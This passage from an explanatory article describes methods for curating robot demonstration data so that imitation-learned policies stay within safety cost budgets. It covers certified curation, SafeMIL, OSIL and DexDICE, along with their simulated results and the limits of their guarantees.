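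The guarantee limits the chance of issuing a wrong certificate to δ, here 10 per cent, across all draws, including those that certify nothing. More than 10 per cent of the certificates issued can therefore be wrong. Haroon and Fleming simulated 6,000 draws for each of several tasks. For the ant-like robot, the procedure issued only 25 certificates, and all of them were wrong. For PointGoal1, where a small robot must reach goals among hazards, it certified a selection in 65 per cent of draws, and 7 per cent of those certificates were wrong. Dividing δ by the chance of certification gives an upper limit on the share of certificates that are wrong, about 15 per cent for PointGoal1. The designer can estimate the chance of certification from the same 200 labels, although the estimate is too high when certificates are rare.

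### When the procedure refuses

If the top 15 per cent fails, the procedure issues no certificate. It still returns a cautiously sized selection, marked as uncertified.

More labels would sometimes help. In the example, a selection with 45 unsafe episodes (15 per cent) is well within the limit but would pass only about half the time. For PointGoal1, collecting 360 labels instead of 200 would raise the chance of a certificate from about two thirds to 90 per cent. But if more than a quarter of the top-scoring episodes are unsafe, the chance stays at or below δ no matter how many labels the designer collects.

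A designer who wants no failures could set the budget to zero and choose a very small α, but this would require more labels. Thirty labelled episodes in the selection are too few to certify an unsafe share of 5 per cent, even if none of them is unsafe. In a large log, that would take 45 labelled episodes in the selection, or about 300 labels overall. Certifying 1 per cent would take about 1,500 labels overall.

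### Twelve tasks within budget and four certificates

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 simulated tasks, with a cost budget of 20 for speed-limit tasks and 25 for navigation tasks. A task counts as within budget if the policy's average cost on it does not exceed the budget.

| Method | Safety labels | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate everything | none | 2 |
| Certified curation | comparisons and 200 episode labels | 12 |
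| Classifier trained on episode labels | 200 episode labels | 11 |
| Imitate every episode within budget | a label on every episode | 12 |
| Imitate every safe segment | a label on every segment | 2 |
| Constrained decision transformer | a cost at every step | 5 |

The constrained decision transformer learns which actions go with a requested reward and total cost. Requesting lower costs raised its count from 5 to 7.

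Certified curation therefore did as well as labelling every episode, but the procedure issued certificates for only four of the 15 tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. The other eight successes came from uncertified selections. The comparisons contributed little to safety, since a classifier trained on the 200 labels alone came within one task of the same total. Their main advantage is that they leave the 200 labels free for the test, whereas a designer who trains on those labels needs others for a certificate.

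The safer policies often earned much less reward. On PointGoal1, a policy that imitated all the data earned 17.5, while the safer policy earned 7.2. Reward fell from 7.5 to about zero on a task where the robot presses buttons, and from 383 to 42 in a separate test with a simulated drone. The procedure does not detect when a policy has stopped doing its task.

### A clean dataset can still produce an unsafe policy

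The certificate covers only the training episodes, not the policy. On Swimmer, only 14.5 per cent of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even policies trained on all the within-budget episodes, and no unsafe ones, went over budget on three tasks. Imitation errors can take a policy into states that no selected episode contains.

Some episodes can also go over budget even when the average is within it. Haroon and Fleming ran the trained policies and estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that at most 22 per cent of episodes across all 15 tasks went over budget, compared with 63 per cent for policies that imitated every episode. This guarantee applies to the policies themselves, but obtaining it requires running them.

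Other algorithms can also use the certified data. The constrained decision transformer had costs of about 37 on both CarGoal1 and PointGoal1 when trained on the full logs, and 6.8 and 5.4 when trained on certified selections. However, its reward fell by about three quarters, to below that of plain imitation. With a looser limit of α = 0.40, its cost on PointGoal1 was 41.5, higher than with no selection. An algorithm that optimizes for high rewards may learn mainly from the remaining unsafe episodes, since those often have the highest rewards.

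### Why weighting single steps fails

A common alternative is to keep all the data and give more weight to the steps that look safer. Haroon and Fleming tried this on nine tasks. The policy stayed within budget on only two tasks when the weights were based on the exact cost of each step, and on only one when they were based on exact discounted future costs. On HalfCheetah, weighting by exact step costs led to an average cost of 235, compared with 106 for imitating all the data without weighting.

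They explain the problem with a corridor in which the robot must choose a safe or a risky action at every step. A fifth of the recorded robots always choose the safe action, and the rest choose it 70 per cent of the time, so 76 per cent of the recorded actions at each step are safe. A policy that copies this mix gets through ten steps without a risky action only 6 per cent of the time. Giving safe actions 20 times the weight raises the safe share to 98.4 per cent per step, but the policy still avoids risky actions for 100 steps only 21 per cent of the time. If the designer keeps only the episodes without a risky action, the policy has no risky actions to copy.

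Dropping every risky step would work just as well in the corridor, so the example is evidence against limiting the size of the weights, not against using single steps in general. In real tasks, the steps just before a failure may look harmless on their own. That may be why imitating safe segments worked on only two of 15 tasks, although Haroon and Fleming attribute the result more broadly to splitting manoeuvres that take many steps.

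Weighting steps by the learned scores did better than using exact costs. It stayed within budget on seven of the nine tasks, perhaps because the scores begin to fall before a violation. But on three of those seven, it earned less than a quarter of the reward from imitating all the data.

### What a wrong label does to the certificate

In the main experiments, the benchmark's own cost function supplied all the labels. In an appendix, Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30 per cent of the comparisons, and in another test they made mistakes more likely when two clips had similar costs. The selections became less clean, but the rate of false certificates never exceeded 10 per cent. This fits the proof, because the comparisons affect only the ranking. The certificate depends on the 200 episode labels, which stayed correct, so these tests don't show what happens when those labels are wrong.

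We can work that out. With an imperfect labeller, the test limits the share of selected episodes that the labeller would mark as unsafe. The only other unsafe episodes are those the labeller would wrongly mark as safe. If these make up a share η of the selection, then whenever the certificate is right about the labels,

true unsafe share ≤ α + η.

In the example with 300 selected episodes, the certificate allows 75 that the labeller would mark as unsafe. If the labeller would miss another 30 unsafe episodes, the selection could contain 105, or 35 per cent. To keep the true share at 25 per cent, the designer would have to test at α = 0.15, and the selection would pass only if the labeller marked at most one of the 30 sampled episodes as unsafe, rather than at most four. Marking safe episodes as unsafe leads only to more refusals.

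The share η has to be measured in the selection, where it can be much larger than in the log. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 episodes in the log, or 10 per cent, involve tailgating, which the labeller doesn't consider unsafe. If the same person compared the clips and the tailgating episodes are otherwise clean, all 200 could be among the 300 top-scoring episodes. The certificate allows another 75 unsafe episodes, so 275 of the 300, or 92 per cent, could be unsafe.

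Random mistakes do much less damage than systematic ones. If the labeller misses one in five unsafe episodes, regardless of kind, the limit rises only from 25 to about 31 per cent. The statistical test can't distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones, since it uses only the labels.

### Learning a cost from bad episodes

Some designers have examples of what went wrong, such as accident recordings or reports of illegal driving, but no reliable examples of safe behaviour. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns a cost for every step from 50 episodes marked as bad and 200 unlabelled ones. All the episodes have high rewards.

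SafeMIL trains the cost function to give a group of bad episodes a higher average cost than a group of unlabelled ones. It compares groups because a single unlabelled episode may also be bad, so comparing episodes one to one would often train the function incorrectly. If only 10 per cent of the unlabelled episodes are good, a group of 64 still contains at least one good episode 99.9 per cent of the time. The paper's theorem treats one good episode as enough to give the unlabelled group a lower average cost, which requires all bad episodes to have about the same cost. The policy then imitates the unlabelled episodes, with less weight on those with a high learned cost.

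Across six simulated tasks, SafeMIL's median safety result was 3.7 times better than the best alternative's. Weighting single steps worked about as well as weighting whole episodes on the two tasks where the researchers compared them, Swimmer and PointGoal1. This is compatible with Haroon and Fleming's results, in which step weighting with learned scores also met the budget on both tasks.

A later method, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), also starts from 50 bad episodes but allows the unlabelled episodes to have any level of cost. It learns a cost for each step and estimates the total future cost of the policy's actions. The policy learns to imitate the unlabelled episodes but is penalised for high future cost. Averaged over six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times safer than the best alternative. Both papers measure cost relative to a reference policy trained with the true costs,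 so these ratios don't show how often a robot fails.

On the speed-limit tasks, OSIL did almost as well with its learned cost as with the true one. On two of the three navigation tasks, policies trained with the learned cost had low cost but got less reward.

The paper also tests wrong labels on one navigation task, where the researchers replaced 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the bad episodes with ordinary ones. Performance fell as the share rose, but at 20 per cent OSIL still beat the alternatives. These mistakes were random, and Burnwal and colleagues warn that if the bad episodes leave out a whole kind of unsafe behaviour, the policy may not learn to avoid it. When they also included low-reward episodes among the bad ones, no method they tested learned a safe policy. Neither SafeMIL nor OSIL comes with a safety guarantee.

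### Staying within safe demonstrations without learning a cost

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) argues against recovering a cost function from demonstrations, because many cost functions fit the same demonstrations. Its method uses a few safe episodes that may be slow, a few fast episodes that may be unsafe, and a larger unlabelled log. The policy imitates the fast episodes as closely as it can while using only actions that the safe demonstrators also took in similar states.

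DexDICE's choice of action doesn't depend on how often the safe demonstrators took it. If a careful driver uses a slow street on nine trips and a fast, equally safe one on the tenth, imitation would mostly choose the slow street, while DexDICE can choose the fast one every time.

To decide what counts as similar, the paper trains a classifier to distinguish safe demonstrations from the unlabelled log. It sets the threshold so that the classifier rejects about 1 per cent of the steps in the safe demonstrations. The paper proves that, with high probability, an ideal policy never leaves the safe region if the demonstrations contain no unsafe steps and the classifier is accurate enough everywhere. This proof doesn't cover the trained policy, because that policy gives every action some probability. The trained policy can also reach a state in which no action passes the classifier.

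With ten safe and ten fast episodes per task, DexDICE stayed within the cost limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks. A version of an older method that copies the safe demonstrators' frequencies stayed within it on 32, but earned less reward on average in all three groups of tasks. On a real wheeled robot, DexDICE reached its goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, taking 17 seconds on average, compared with 36 for imitating the safe episodes alone. If the trials were independent, ten successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

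Like inverse constraint learning, DexDICE relies on the designer to pick demonstrations that really are safe. Seo, Shyn and colleagues report that it tolerates moderate corruption of these demonstrations, but their theorem assumes none.
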